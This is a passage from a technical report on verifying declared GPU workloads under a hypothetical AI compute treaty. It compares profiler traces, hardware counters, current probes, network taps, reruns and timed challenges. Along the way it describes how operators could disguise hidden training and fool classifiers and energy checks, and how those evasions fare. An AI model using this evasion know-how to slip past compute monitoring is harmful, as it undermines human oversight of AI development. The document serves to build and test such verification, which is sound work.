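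*Why the Slow Operator Is Slow* (Yotta Labs, 2026) notes that engineers measure counters and operation times with different tools, in different passes. Yotta Labs built a profiler that attaches the counters to PyTorch operations. An inspector without such a tool has to match the two records by the order of the kernels, which works only if the job does the same thing in each pass.

Repeating every kernel on a live service would keep users waiting. *SLIM* avoided this by running vLLM without its web server, feeding it made-up requests and advancing it one step at a time. An inspector could ask for the same setup on one machine, use it to learn how the declared model affects the counters, and then poll the live servers without repeating kernels.

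### Three sums that have to agree

#### Arithmetic

The arithmetic that the trace implies should match what the matrix units did. For all matrix multiplications in a period,

Σ 2*mkn* ≈ activity × peak speed × duration

The peak speed has to be the peak at the GPU's actual clock speed. An H100 reaches its advertised peak at 1,830 MHz. If heat or a power limit lowers the clock to 1,400 MHz, 50% activity is only 38% of the advertised peak.

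*TokenJoule* (2026) shows roughly how closely predicted work should match the hardware counters. It predicts a job's matrix arithmetic and memory traffic from a description of the model, then compares the predictions with Nsight Compute's counters. It replays whole steps without clearing the caches, so that they stay in a realistic state. Across 151 runs of prefill, decode and training, with models of 0.36 to 30 billion parameters, the average error was 3.3% on A100s and 6.6% on H100s. A mismatch of 30% therefore needs an explanation, but 5% is not grounds for an accusation. Errors may be larger for bigger models running on many servers, even when nobody has falsified the trace.

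#### Bytes

According to *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026), multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix, with *b* bytes per number, reads (*M* + *N*)*Kb* bytes and writes *MNb* bytes.

These two numbers can expose a relabeled weight gradient, which arithmetic and timing alone may not. The formula gives the same total for all three multiplications of a linear layer, but divides it differently. For the earlier example of 4,096 tokens, an 8,192 by 28,672 weight matrix and 16-bit numbers:

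| Multiplication | Reads (MB) | Writes (MB) | Total (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 537 | 235 | 772 |
| Input gradient | 705 | 67 | 772 |
| Weight gradient | 302 | 470 | 772 |

If a trace lists a forward multiplication but the counters show 302 MB read and 470 MB written, the kernel was probably computing a weight gradient. Real counts will differ from these figures because a GPU may read parts of a large matrix more than once or keep a small result in its cache, and many jobs store weight gradients as 32-bit numbers, which doubles the amount written. This check needs per-kernel counters because polled memory activity doesn't separate reads from writes.

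#### Messages

The sizes of the collectives in the trace, adjusted for the method the GPUs use to run them, should add up to the bytes counted on the links. The speed of the links also sets a minimum time for each transfer. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* uses 396 GB per second as the speed of an H100's NVLink. Sending 3.5 GB of gradients at that rate takes about 9 milliseconds, so a trace that shows the transfer taking 3 milliseconds is wrong.

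Starting a collective takes at least about 5 microseconds, even for a small message, so a decode step with 160 all-reduces spends at least about 0.8 milliseconds on communication unless they overlap.

### A server that does five times its declared work

Suppose an operator declares that a server with eight H100s processes 20 million tokens an hour with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Serving takes two calculations per weight for each token, or 140 billion per token, plus a little for attention. That makes 2.8 × 10^18 calculations an hour, or 97 trillion per second on each GPU. *SLIM* gives an H100's peak as 989 trillion per second, so the matrix units should be running at about 10% of peak, but the counters show 50% after correction for the clock.

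The inspector should first add up the arithmetic in the trace for the same GPUs and period:

| Declaration | Trace | Counters | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | The trace is complete, but the declaration leaves out some work |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | The trace leaves out some work |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The three agree, though all could be false |

#### When the declaration is too low

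If the trace also shows 50%, several innocent explanations are possible, and the inspector can calculate what each would require. Ding and colleagues estimate that attention takes 4*LHQS* calculations per token in serving, where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of heads, *Q* the size of each head and *S* the length of the text in tokens. For this Llama, that is 2.6 million times *S* calculations per token.

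| Innocent explanation | What it would take to fill the gap | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The declaration counts answers but not prompts | Four prompt tokens for every answer token | Prefill in the trace, request logs |
| Speculative decoding | The main model checks five tokens for each one it keeps | Verification steps, kernels from the draft model |
| Users cancel requests, or the service discards some answers | 80 million unused tokens an hour | Request logs |
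| Very long texts | An average length of about 214,000 tokens | Memory traffic |
| Another permitted model on the same GPUs | Four times as much arithmetic as the declared model | Process list, a second set of layer widths |

The most likely cause is that the declared token count leaves out prompts. Four prompt tokens per answer token would be normal for a service that summarizes documents, and the operator could easily have counted only the output tokens it sells.

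Long texts can't explain the gap if the server is mostly decoding. At 214,000 tokens, each request's cache is 70 GB, so producing 20 million tokens an hour would require each GPU to read about 49 TB per second, while an H100 can read only about 3 TB per second. Prefill could do that much attention with less memory traffic, because many tokens share each read, but then the trace would contain very long prompts.

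#### When the trace is too low

If the trace shows only 10%, uncounted prompts can't explain the gap, because their prefill would be in the trace. The remaining innocent explanations include measurement faults, such as the profiler dropping records, recording a CUDA graph as one item, or missing another program on the GPU. Padding could also explain the gap. Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so the hardware may do more arithmetic than the recorded shapes imply. But the server would have to pad every batch of 32 requests to 160 rows to produce a gap this large, which a rerun on one machine would confirm or rule out.

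Once those causes are ruled out, the remaining explanation is undeclared work that someone removed from the trace. That work amounts to 1.14 × 10^19 FLOP an hour. At that rate, one server would reach 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold in the draft treaty, in 36 days, and a hundred servers would together reach 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit, in the same time.

The hidden work is unlikely to be ordinary training of the 70-billion-parameter model. Weights, gradients and Adam optimizer state take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB in total, but eight H100s have only 640 GB. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 112 GB, which would fit in memory alongside the serving workload. The spare compute could train it on about 270 million tokens an hour.

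The link counters help distinguish heavier serving from hidden training. The declared service should send about 25 GB per second from each GPU. If it is processing five times as many tokens, that rises to 127 GB per second. But if each GPU trains its own copy of the small model and exchanges gradients every four million tokens, the training adds less than 0.5 GB per second. A high arithmetic rate with low link traffic is therefore more suspicious than a high arithmetic rate alone. High link traffic wouldn't rule out training, because an operator who knew this could send useless data between the GPUs.

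Memory use is less helpful here because serving engines often reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start, and an operator could make room for the small model by configuring the engine to reserve less.

### Wave checks the size of a model

The server's counters can also test whether it is running a model of the declared size. *Wave*, the code published with a 2026 paper by Xu, Gong and colleagues (GitHub account sept-usc), collects per-kernel counters with Nsight Compute and treats the model's dimensions as unknowns. Given a claimed limit on the model's size, it searches for a model that breaks the limit but would still produce the measured counters, and the claim fails if it finds one.

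A simplified case shows why it is easier to test a size limit than to recover the exact design. Suppose a linear layer has *K* inputs and *N* outputs, and a decode step handles four requests. If *K* is 1,024 and *N* is 4,096, the counters should show 33.6 million calculations and 8.4 MB read. Dividing the calculations by 2 × 4 gives 4.2 million weights, which is *K* × *N*. To separate *K* from *N*, a solver could subtract the weights from the total count of numbers read, leaving the 4 × *K* inputs, or 4,096 numbers. But a 0.1% error in the measured bytes is about as large as that remainder. The number of weights is therefore easy to estimate, but many combinations of *K* and *N* fit the data almost equally well.

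Wave has tests for two kinds of limit:

- **A minimum size.** A customer who pays for a large model may want to know that the cloud company isn't serving a smaller one. The tests use GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three GPUs: the RTX 4090, the RTX 5080 and the H100. Each run produces two tokens, and Wave checks the counters for the second, which comes from a decode step.
- **A maximum size.** An operator might try to pass off a large model as a small one by splitting its layers into several smaller multiplications. The tests cover 14 versions of a small model: one unsplit, three with every layer split, and ten with one to five random layers split.

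For each limit, Wave tests one true claim and one false claim, each 25% away from the model's real size. A false positive is a true claim that Wave rejects, and a false negative is a false claim that it accepts. sept-usc provides the scripts and measurements for counting both.

Rahman and Tajdari instead describe Wave as a method that separates families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 counters per kernel. That figure isn't the success rate of the size check, because recognizing a family is a different task from testing a size limit. Neither task distinguishes training from serving. For that, Wave would be more useful as a supporting check, for instance to confirm that the server in the worked case runs a 70-billion-parameter model.

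Reading Wave's counters with Nsight Compute is also slow. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long, and thirty seconds of serving would take between 6.5 and 27 minutes. They rightly argue against using Nsight Compute for continuous monitoring for this reason. But Wave needs only one decode step, and a five-millisecond step would still finish in under 0.3 seconds, plus the time to set up the tool. An occasional check at a random moment is therefore practical if the job was started with the profiler available.

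### Classifying a GPU from nine readings a second

By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari take coarse readings of every GPU all the time. They poll nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the host.

Simple thresholds on such readings wouldn't work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. The classifier therefore uses changes in the readings over time. For each window of, say, 30 seconds, it calculates 166 features, such as how much the power varies and whether it repeats at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, then estimates the probability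 of training.

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were serving, and 185 were other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training. It did almost as well with five-second windows. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the data the classifier learned from, it still identified undisguised jobs on that model with at least 99.4% accuracy.

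They then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. To measure how it copes with something new, they left out one family of disguises at a time and tested the classifier on that family. For disguises built without knowledge of the classifier, it detected 95.2% on average. Disguises that spread training over several GPUs did worst, with at least 99.6% detected. Only five of the 20 families had average detection below 90%:

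| Disguise | Knowledge of the classifier | Detected when unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-rank fine-tuning mixed with serving | Yes | 42.6% |
| Training at low GPU utilization | No | 59.1% |
| Training with automatically controlled utilization | No | 80.4% |
| Training mixed with serving | No | 87.3% |
| Full fine-tuning mixed with serving | Yes | 87.4% |

These results are strong, but Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the tests left out serving many users at once. Inspectors will see that workload most often at a declared serving site, and its readings depend on when requests arrive, so the false-positive rate there could be quite different from 3.06%. The disguises also used only PyTorch, not custom kernels, which would give an operator finer control over the readings.

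#### Does training have to use three times the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as serving, it must also use three times as much energy.

*TokenJoule*'s A100 measurements can be used to test this. One 16-bit matrix calculation uses 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and moving one byte to or from main memory uses about 105 picojoules. The table applies these figures to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The decode rows assume an average text length of about 1,560 tokens, as in SGLang's example batch, and the other two rows assume 4,096 tokens per pass. All rows leave out idle power, on-chip caches, links and intermediate results.

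| Work | Arithmetic (J per token) | Weights and gradients (J per token) | Cache (J per token) | Total (J per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.29 | 0.01 | – | 0.30 |
| Prefill | 0.10 | 0.004 | – | 0.10 |
| Decode, 512 requests | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Decode, 64 requests | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Training uses three times as much energy per token as prefill, but only 1.7 times as much as decode in batches of 512. Decode in batches of 64 uses more energy per token than training, because the GPU has to read all the weights to produce those 64 tokens, and reading them takes more energy than the arithmetic.

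An inspector also needs to know the number of tokens, because a GPU could use the same amount of energy serving many tokens or training on fewer. Energy use is evidence of hidden training only if the inspector can compare it with a measure of output that the operator can't exaggerate, so the operator's own request log isn't enough.

The classifier doesn't depend on this argument. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari deploy, one stage separates AI from other work, and the next separates training from serving. The second stage uses only patterns over time, not absolute levels of power and memory, so its accuracy is evidence that training has a recognizable pattern over time.

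#### Estimating arithmetic from power

Power can still give a rough estimate of how much training a known training job has done. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes an experiment with two V100 GPUs, which train copies of the same model and exchange gradients over NVLink. The estimator starts with the energy used above idle and subtracts what went to other things:

FLOP = (*E* − *aD* − *bN* − *Pt*) / *c*

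Here *E* is the energy, *D* the data moved to and from memory, *N* the data sent over NVLink and *t* the running time. The constants *a*, *b*, *P* and *c* come from jobs whose arithmetic is already known.

On 88 small training configurations, this formula had a median error of 15.1%. Leaving out memory and link traffic reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network with all three signals reached 10.4%. The experimenter then tried to make the estimates too low. Capping the GPUs' power had little effect, but unusually large batches raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate missed 41% of the arithmetic. Six-second pauses also made the monitoring software count one job as four, which matters if an agreement sets a threshold for each run. An inspector can avoid that by adding up each GPU's arithmetic over weeks.

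An error of 41% is small compared with the fivefold gap in the worked case, but the estimator was calibrated only on training jobs. By *TokenJoule*'s figures, decode in batches of 64 uses almost four times as much energy per calculation as training. A power-only estimator calibrated on training could therefore overestimate an honest server's arithmetic several times over. The inspector should establish what kind of job is running before converting its power into FLOP.

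#### What if the operator knows the classifier?

In the fifth round of their tests, Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the previous round's classifier. They call this a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

That seems a fair description for a national regulator that watches cloud customers. Between rival states, though, operators would ordinarily know how the program works without stealing anything. A government is unlikely to let a secret program, which its rival may have written, decide whether its data centers broke an agreement, so it would want to examine the program first.

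The detection rate usually cited for this situation, 43–87%, is probably too optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari measured it after retraining the classifier on other disguises from the same round, so the evader had studied an older version than the one it faced. Against the version the evader had studied, detection ranged from 6% to 100%, depending on the disguise. If treaty partners can inspect every update, plans should assume the lower end of that range. Retraining raised detection of the known disguises to 100%, so frequent updates would help, but only until the operator adapts to them.

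The parties could publish the method but keep the sampling times secret. Secrecy works against an operator who pauses training during captures, but not against one who disguises training all day.

Disclosing the sums weakens them much less. An operator gains little from learning that arithmetic, bytes and messages have to agree, because disguising training by changing its timing doesn't remove the calculations. To satisfy the sums, the operator has to reduce the training, declare more serving than it does, or falsify the counters. A treaty should therefore have inspectors use the classifier to choose which GPUs to examine, and the sums and the full trace to decide what those GPUs were doing.

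### What it would take to trust the counters

All these checks fail if the operator can change the counter readings, because an operator who forged both the trace and the counters could make them agree. Agreement is good evidence that a trace is genuine when it comes from a cloud customer, who controls neither the driver nor the counters, but weak evidence when it comes from a site operator with ordinary GPUs.

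Rahman and Tajdari want protected, signed readings and secure boot. They also want the hardware to confirm that the classifier is the agreed one, since an operator could otherwise replace it with a version that labels everything as serving.

To check a trace's sums, it would help if the GPU signed running totals instead of momentary readings. If an operator withholds a minute of power readings, the energy used in that minute is missing from the record. With a running total of matrix arithmetic, the next signed report would still include the arithmetic done in that minute. Each signed report should also identify the GPU, the period covered, and the number of times the total has been reset.

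#### Moving the comparison into the GPU

*ShadowScope* (2025) goes further and proposes a GPU that compares the counters itself. Its hardware version works in four steps:

1. A small unit in each of the GPU's processors collects counter samples while a kernel runs.
2. The units send the samples across the GPU's internal network to a validator.
3. The validator loads the expected values, recorded during an earlier trusted run, from the GPU's main memory.
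4. It calculates the difference and compares it with a threshold.

The counting hardware is small. Each processor's counting unit has eight 32-bit counters, so a GPU with 132 processors, like the H100, would need 1,056 counters, which hold about 4 KB in total. The validator's buffer for expected values is 144 bytes. Most of the slowdown comes from moving the samples and expected values around the GPU.

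ShadowScope looks for kernels that behave differently from a trusted run, such as ones an attacker has altered. With a register of approved kernels, the GPU could use this method to check that a kernel with an approved name does the approved work. The method wouldn't detect training made up entirely of approved multiplications unless the reference also covered the order and size of the steps. The expected values sit in the GPU's main memory, where an operator might be able to replace them, so the validator should accept only values with a valid signature.

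#### The conflict with confidential computing

The monitoring software could also run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose code and data the host can't read or change. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) thinks this could make it possible to monitor AI systems while preserving users' privacy, but is unsure whether the security assumptions are acceptable. For a treaty, those assumptions include that the environment can resist physical attacks by the operator.

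NVIDIA's confidential computing mode turns off kernel tracing and also disables the performance counters on the H100. A separate developer setting turns the counters back on but removes the protections. With today's products, an inspector therefore cannot get detailed counters from a GPU while it is protected.

A treaty would need something in between, such as a protected mode in which the GPU signs a few totals each minute for matrix arithmetic, bytes read and written, and link traffic. These totals reveal far less about a model or its users than counters for each kernel, and they are enough for the arithmetic and message sums. Detecting a single relabeled multiplication would still require counters for that kernel. NVIDIA would have to build this mode, and the parties would have to trust that it had done so honestly.

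## Checking a trace against evidence the site operator does not control

An operator can forge the counter readings along with the trace, so the inspector also needs a record from an instrument the operator can't alter, such as a current probe on the GPU's power cables or a tap on the network. The inspector can also give the operator's GPUs tasks to run, or repeat some of the operator's work on other machines.

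### Lining up a trace with a current probe

A GPU usually draws a lot of current during large matrix multiplications, less during an optimizer step and least when it is idle. The times in a trace therefore predict when the current should change. An inspector could test that prediction in four steps:

1. A probe that the inspector owns records the current during the capture. The operator hands over the trace without seeing this recording.
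2. Software converts the trace into a predicted current curve.
3. The software shifts the curve in time until it fits the recording as well as possible, because the two clocks will differ. One shift, with a small correction for drift, has to fit the whole capture.
4. The inspector looks for events that appear in only one of the two records.

Suppose a hidden job trains an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200. At 28 bytes of memory traffic per parameter, each Adam update takes at least 47 milliseconds, and the current should dip for about that long. If the operator deletes the update from the trace, the dip remains in the recording of the current. The operator may not be able to pass the dip off as an idle gap either, because Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the signal during an optimizer update lies at low frequencies, while an idle GPU produces high-frequency noise and a tone at 500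 kHz.

The comparison should be especially good at detecting an old honest trace passed off as a current one. On a busy server, the timing of prefill and decode depends on when users send requests, so yesterday's trace would have bursts at the wrong times, and no single time shift would line them all up. The comparison is weaker for very regular work, because an old trace of near-identical steps might fit after a shift.

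A probe can't check the kernel names or shapes in a trace. If the operator relabels a weight gradient as a forward multiplication, the trace's times still match the measured current. Short kernels are also hard to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp found almost all of the signal below 20 kHz, where a full cycle lasts at least 50 microseconds. Every decode multiplication in the earlier eight-GPU Llama example takes less than that.

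The closest experiments test whether current alone reveals training, or whether it differs from earlier recordings of permitted work. They don't line up a profiler trace with a probe recording in this way. Kimpson and colleagues write in their study of data-center power that claims about what reaches an external sensor remain predictions until someone measures on the chip and outside it at the same time.

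### Recognizing training from the current alone

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of its current while it ran undisguised workloads. These covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded both serving and training, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier uses 30 features of the signal's frequencies and rhythm, none of which depends on the absolute current. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data, and about 95% accurate when they kept only one sample in 256, so an inspector may not need a very fast recorder.

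They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. For each disguise, the table shows how often it was detected by a classifier whose training data included the other three, as a 95% interval across the models. The last column shows the loss of training speed compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, for four of the models.

| Disguise | How it works | Detected | Training speed lost |
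| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chunked optimizer | Splits each update into pieces with serving in between | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | Slows the training down | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | Mixes training steps with decoy serving | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted low-rank fine-tuning | Hides a brief adapter update in a long stretch of serving | 48–88% | 34–69% |

In diluted low-rank fine-tuning, the update fills only about 1% of the recording, so it barely changes features calculated over all five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for a single deep dip with more than half of its signal below 10 kHz, which raised detection to 98–100%.

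The disguises slow training down. With a 28% loss of speed, the same training takes 1.4 times as much GPU time, and with a 69% loss it takes 3.3 times as much.

The main weakness of these results is that the "serving" recordings contain only prefill. Real services also decode, and memory bandwidth limits decode much as it limits the optimizer step. A rule based on quiet dips might therefore raise false alarms when a server switches from prefill to decode.

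Kimpson found further signs that such a classifier may not transfer well. He took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on his own recordings from the same model of GPU. The classifier hardened against disguises labeled all of his declared prefill as training. The other, trained only on undisguised work, labeled 2.4% of it as training but completely missed a training job that shared the GPU with serving.

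### Comparing the current with recordings of declared work

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The inspector records the declared work on the monitored GPU, then flags any activity that looks different. The inspector uses one set of recordings to characterize decode, prefill and idle, and another to set the threshold so that 5% of the five-second windows in that second set would exceed it.

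Kimpson hid training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes inside work declared as serving. The monitor detected all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. But he used one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, the test included less than half an hour of declared decode, and the disguises didn't adapt to the monitor. The margin was also thin. The hidden job that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658, and the threshold's uncertainty range extended up to 0.641.

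An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor also flagged non-AI work and a job that computed updates but discarded them all. A trace could help the inspector find out which kind of work set off the alarm.

#### How the reference can fail

The recordings of declared work, called the reference, come from a GPU on which the operator controls the software. Mistakes in them can be obvious or invisible:

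- **Idle missing from both sets.** The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, so an inspector would quickly notice the problem.
- **Idle present only in the set that fixes the threshold.** Idle scored as unfamiliar and pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.
- **Training in the set that fixes the threshold.** Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of declared work was enough to hide the job that shared the GPU with serving.

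A monitor that raises no flags may therefore be broken. One test is to run known training and see whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all the undisguised training, while the one with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%. This test would not expose the 90 seconds of training, though, because the monitor they corrupted still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The inspector should also test the monitor with training that looks as much like declared work as possible, such as a job that shares the GPU with serving.

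The inspector also has to make sure that the operator can't train while making the reference, and should record it over several days. References that Kimpson built from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged 29% of decode from other days. The inspector could keep the operator away from the reference by recording it on the inspector's own GPU, but then the patterns would have to carry over from one GPU to another.

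### Why total energy is not enough

An inspector could ignore the pattern and check only that a GPU used the right amount of energy for its declared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work would pass such a check on an A100. The worst-case bound is 1.16 "machines", meaning 1.16 times as many operations as the GPU could do at its full 16-bit speed.

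The bound, β, is the smaller of two limits:

β = min { [*h*(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>) + Δ*P*/*F*] / *r*<sub>c</sub>, (1 − *h*)γ }

The left-hand limit is the energy available for hidden work, and the right-hand limit is the time available. *h* is the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*<sub>hi</sub> and *r*<sub>lo</sub> are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *r*<sub>c</sub> is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Δ*P* is the uncertainty in the power used for everything except computation, *F* is the GPU's peak 16-bit speed, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work can run in its own number format.

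The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

1. The declared work is 131 trillion operations per second. Each takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The work may need only 144 watts, but the inspector has to accept up to 287.
2. The overhead is uncertain by another 41 watts, so the operator has about 184 watts to spend on hidden work.
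3. The cheapest hidden operation, in an 8-bit format, takes 0.51 picojoules. The spare power pays for about 361 trillion of these per second, or 1.16 times the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion.
4. The GPU is free for 58% of the time and runs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so the hidden work just fits.

This bound is deliberately pessimistic. The operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which trains nothing, and a real job may not reach all the extremes at once. For hidden 16-bit work, a more likely choice for training a large model, the bound is 0.66. But the problem also occurs with real jobs. Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of them that used equal energy, and one of the cheating jobs did 0.41 machines' worth of hidden work.

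Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.34, assuming that the inspector's and operator's GPUs use nearly the same energy per operation. This also requires knowing the operator's clock speed, because the GPU's voltage changes with it. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1, and no method of observing it reliably from outside is ready for use. Adding all the further restrictions considered, including that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the real 8-bit model layers that were measured, lowers the bound to 0.059.

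Even that share could be too much for a large fleet. If it applied to a million GPUs, it would equal the full capacity of 59,000, about twice the 29,000 needed for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example. This comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their bound to many GPUs.

The calculation covers only total energy, while the current-probe experiments use changes in power over time. An inspector with a trace should therefore compare the timing of its events with the measured current before checking whether the energy totals match.

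### Meters and taps farther from the GPU

Probes on individual GPUs may be hard to install. Baker and colleagues note that measuring each chip's power precisely might require redesigning the server to fit a sensor between the chip and its power supply. Meters for racks or whole buildings are more practical, but the inspector then needs traces from all the GPUs that the meter covers.

These slower meters could still check the step time. If a trace shows training steps of 1.1 seconds, the power should rise and fall about 0.9 times per second. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues tracked such a cycle as it sped up and slowed down, and detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second can erase a one-second cycle. An operator with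 enough energy storage could also hide the cycle by keeping the measured power constant.

#### Network taps

Training across servers also produces network traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten note that gradient exchange stays on the internal network, so recording it requires a tap inside the data center. Baker and colleagues think that tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult. Links between servers are slower and more standardized, but traffic from training that fits within one server would not cross them.

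At 100 GB per second, storing everything from one tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. To check a trace, the inspector mainly needs the times and sizes of the transfers. Recording these in 16 bytes every millisecond would take up 16 KB per second. If the operator removed a gradient exchange between servers from the trace, the tap would still show the burst of traffic. Encryption would hide what the burst contained but not when it occurred.

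*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap at the edge of the data center that hashes everything entering or leaving. The inspector receives only the hashes, and can later require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator can monitor the line to the inspector through an optical splitter to confirm that it carries only hashes.

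This tap is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of hidden work. It doesn't detect that work directly, but it could check whether a supposed public service delivers its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that streaming adds about 200 bytes to each token, so a server that streams 20 million tokens an hour should send about 4 GB. If the traces show decoding at that rate but far less data leaves the site, the tokens may be training data for another model. The tap is still a design, and the researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

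### Repeating the work on the inspector's machines

#### Replaying the kernels

The inspector can run the kernels listed in a trace on a GPU of the same type, using made-up inputs with the recorded shapes. This needs the kernel binaries but not the model's weights or users' data. It shows whether the recorded durations are realistic and can expose a multiplication whose recorded shape is too large or too small for its duration.

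A successful replay doesn't show that the trace came from the claimed GPU at the claimed time, because a genuine recording from another GPU or time would also pass. Replaying the trace with made-up inputs also gives a poor estimate of power use. On the A100, changing the input values changed the energy used by the same multiplication by almost a factor of two.

#### Rerunning sampled steps

A stronger check is to rerun the declared program from a saved state, with the real weights and inputs. The inspector can then compare its outputs, kernels and durations with the operator's. A match establishes that the declared work really gives the declared results, but not that the operator had to do that work to produce the declaration, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate thing for the inspector to establish.

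They describe several ways to cheat:

- "Training" code could copy finished weights hidden in the data instead of calculating updates. The inspector can replace the backward pass with one known to be correct and see whether the results change.
- An operator could join records from different runs. Random samples will rarely land on the joins, so the inspector also needs a cheap test that covers every segment.
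- An operator could declare the same job twice, or include calculations that never ran, to account for GPU time spent on something else. The inspector can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results as well as final ones.

Repeating a serving workload takes little computing time. A 30-second capture from an eight-GPU server takes four GPU-minutes to repeat, so a hundred would take under seven GPU-hours, plus time to load the model. A training step that used thousands of GPUs is much harder to repeat, because the inspector needs a similar cluster or a lot of time.

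Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the computation required. The inspector needs the weights and perhaps users' prompts, so the rerun has to take place on a cluster that both sides have secured. Even if the operator is honest, the rerun's results can differ slightly from the original ones because of the hardware and the order of calculations. Baker and colleagues think that operators can control this variation in serving with little overhead. They are less certain about training, although in some experiments the differences were small compared with signs of cheating.

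An inspector can rerun the declared job perfectly and still miss a second job that ran beside it. To find the second job, the inspector has to compare the rerun's running time and electrical current with the original's. Even a tap that captured the kernels would not fully rule out a hidden job. Baker and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

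### Timed challenge tasks

In a timed challenge, the inspector sends the GPU a task that contains fresh random numbers and measures how long the answer takes. If other work is using the same part of the GPU, the answer should come late. Monfared and colleagues tested four such tasks on T4 and H100 GPUs:

| Task | What the GPU does | What a late answer suggests | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
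| Hash puzzle | Tries inputs until one gives a hash below a target | Other work is using the processors or memory | Constant load, and many samples because solving times vary widely |
| Sequential delay | Squares large numbers repeatedly, each result depending on the last | Other work is using the general-purpose units | Constant load |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplies matrices as large as 32,768 by 32,768 | Other work is using the matrix units | High power |
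| Memory test | Hashes a block of random data that should already be in GPU memory | The operator has moved the data to make room | Up to most of the GPU's memory |

The inspector can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If the GPU returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the inspector chooses a random vector *x* and checks that *A*(*Bx*) equals *Cx*, allowing for rounding. One check has at least a 50% chance of catching a wrong answer, and the five checks that Monfared and colleagues use raise that minimum to about 97%.

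An operator could pass the three computing tasks by pausing the hidden job whenever a challenge arrives. The memory test is harder to evade because the data has to stay in GPU memory between challenges. When Monfared and colleagues moved a 60 GB block from an H100's memory to the host, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer.

With that block in place, an 80 GB H100 has 20 GB left. Ordinary training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so each GPU could hold only about 1.25 billion parameters, though an operator could spread a larger model over many GPUs. The block would also constrain an honest server. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needs 17.5 GB on each of eight GPUs, which leaves only 2.5 GB per GPU for the key-value cache. The block should therefore be no larger than the memory the declared workload leaves unused. Baker and colleagues suggest a related memory check that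 could use the declared model's weights instead of random data, so it need not take up extra space.

None of these tasks distinguishes training from serving. A fast answer shows that some GPU of the right type had spare capacity, but not necessarily the one under inspection. Monfared and colleagues can recognize a GPU model from its rounding errors, but not an individual GPU, so an operator could keep an identical GPU free to answer challenges. They haven't set thresholds or measured error rates, and they don't present the tasks as proof that a GPU ran its declared work correctly.

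Challenges might be more useful as time stamps. If the inspector sends one at a secret moment during a capture, its kernels should appear in the trace and its load in the probe recording. An old trace wouldn't contain those kernels. The operator could add them to the file, but the rest of the trace would still have to match the current recorded by the probe.

### Which checks to use first

When an inspector doubts a trace, the best order is to save evidence that may soon disappear, then do the cheap checks, and leave those that need the operator's secrets until last:

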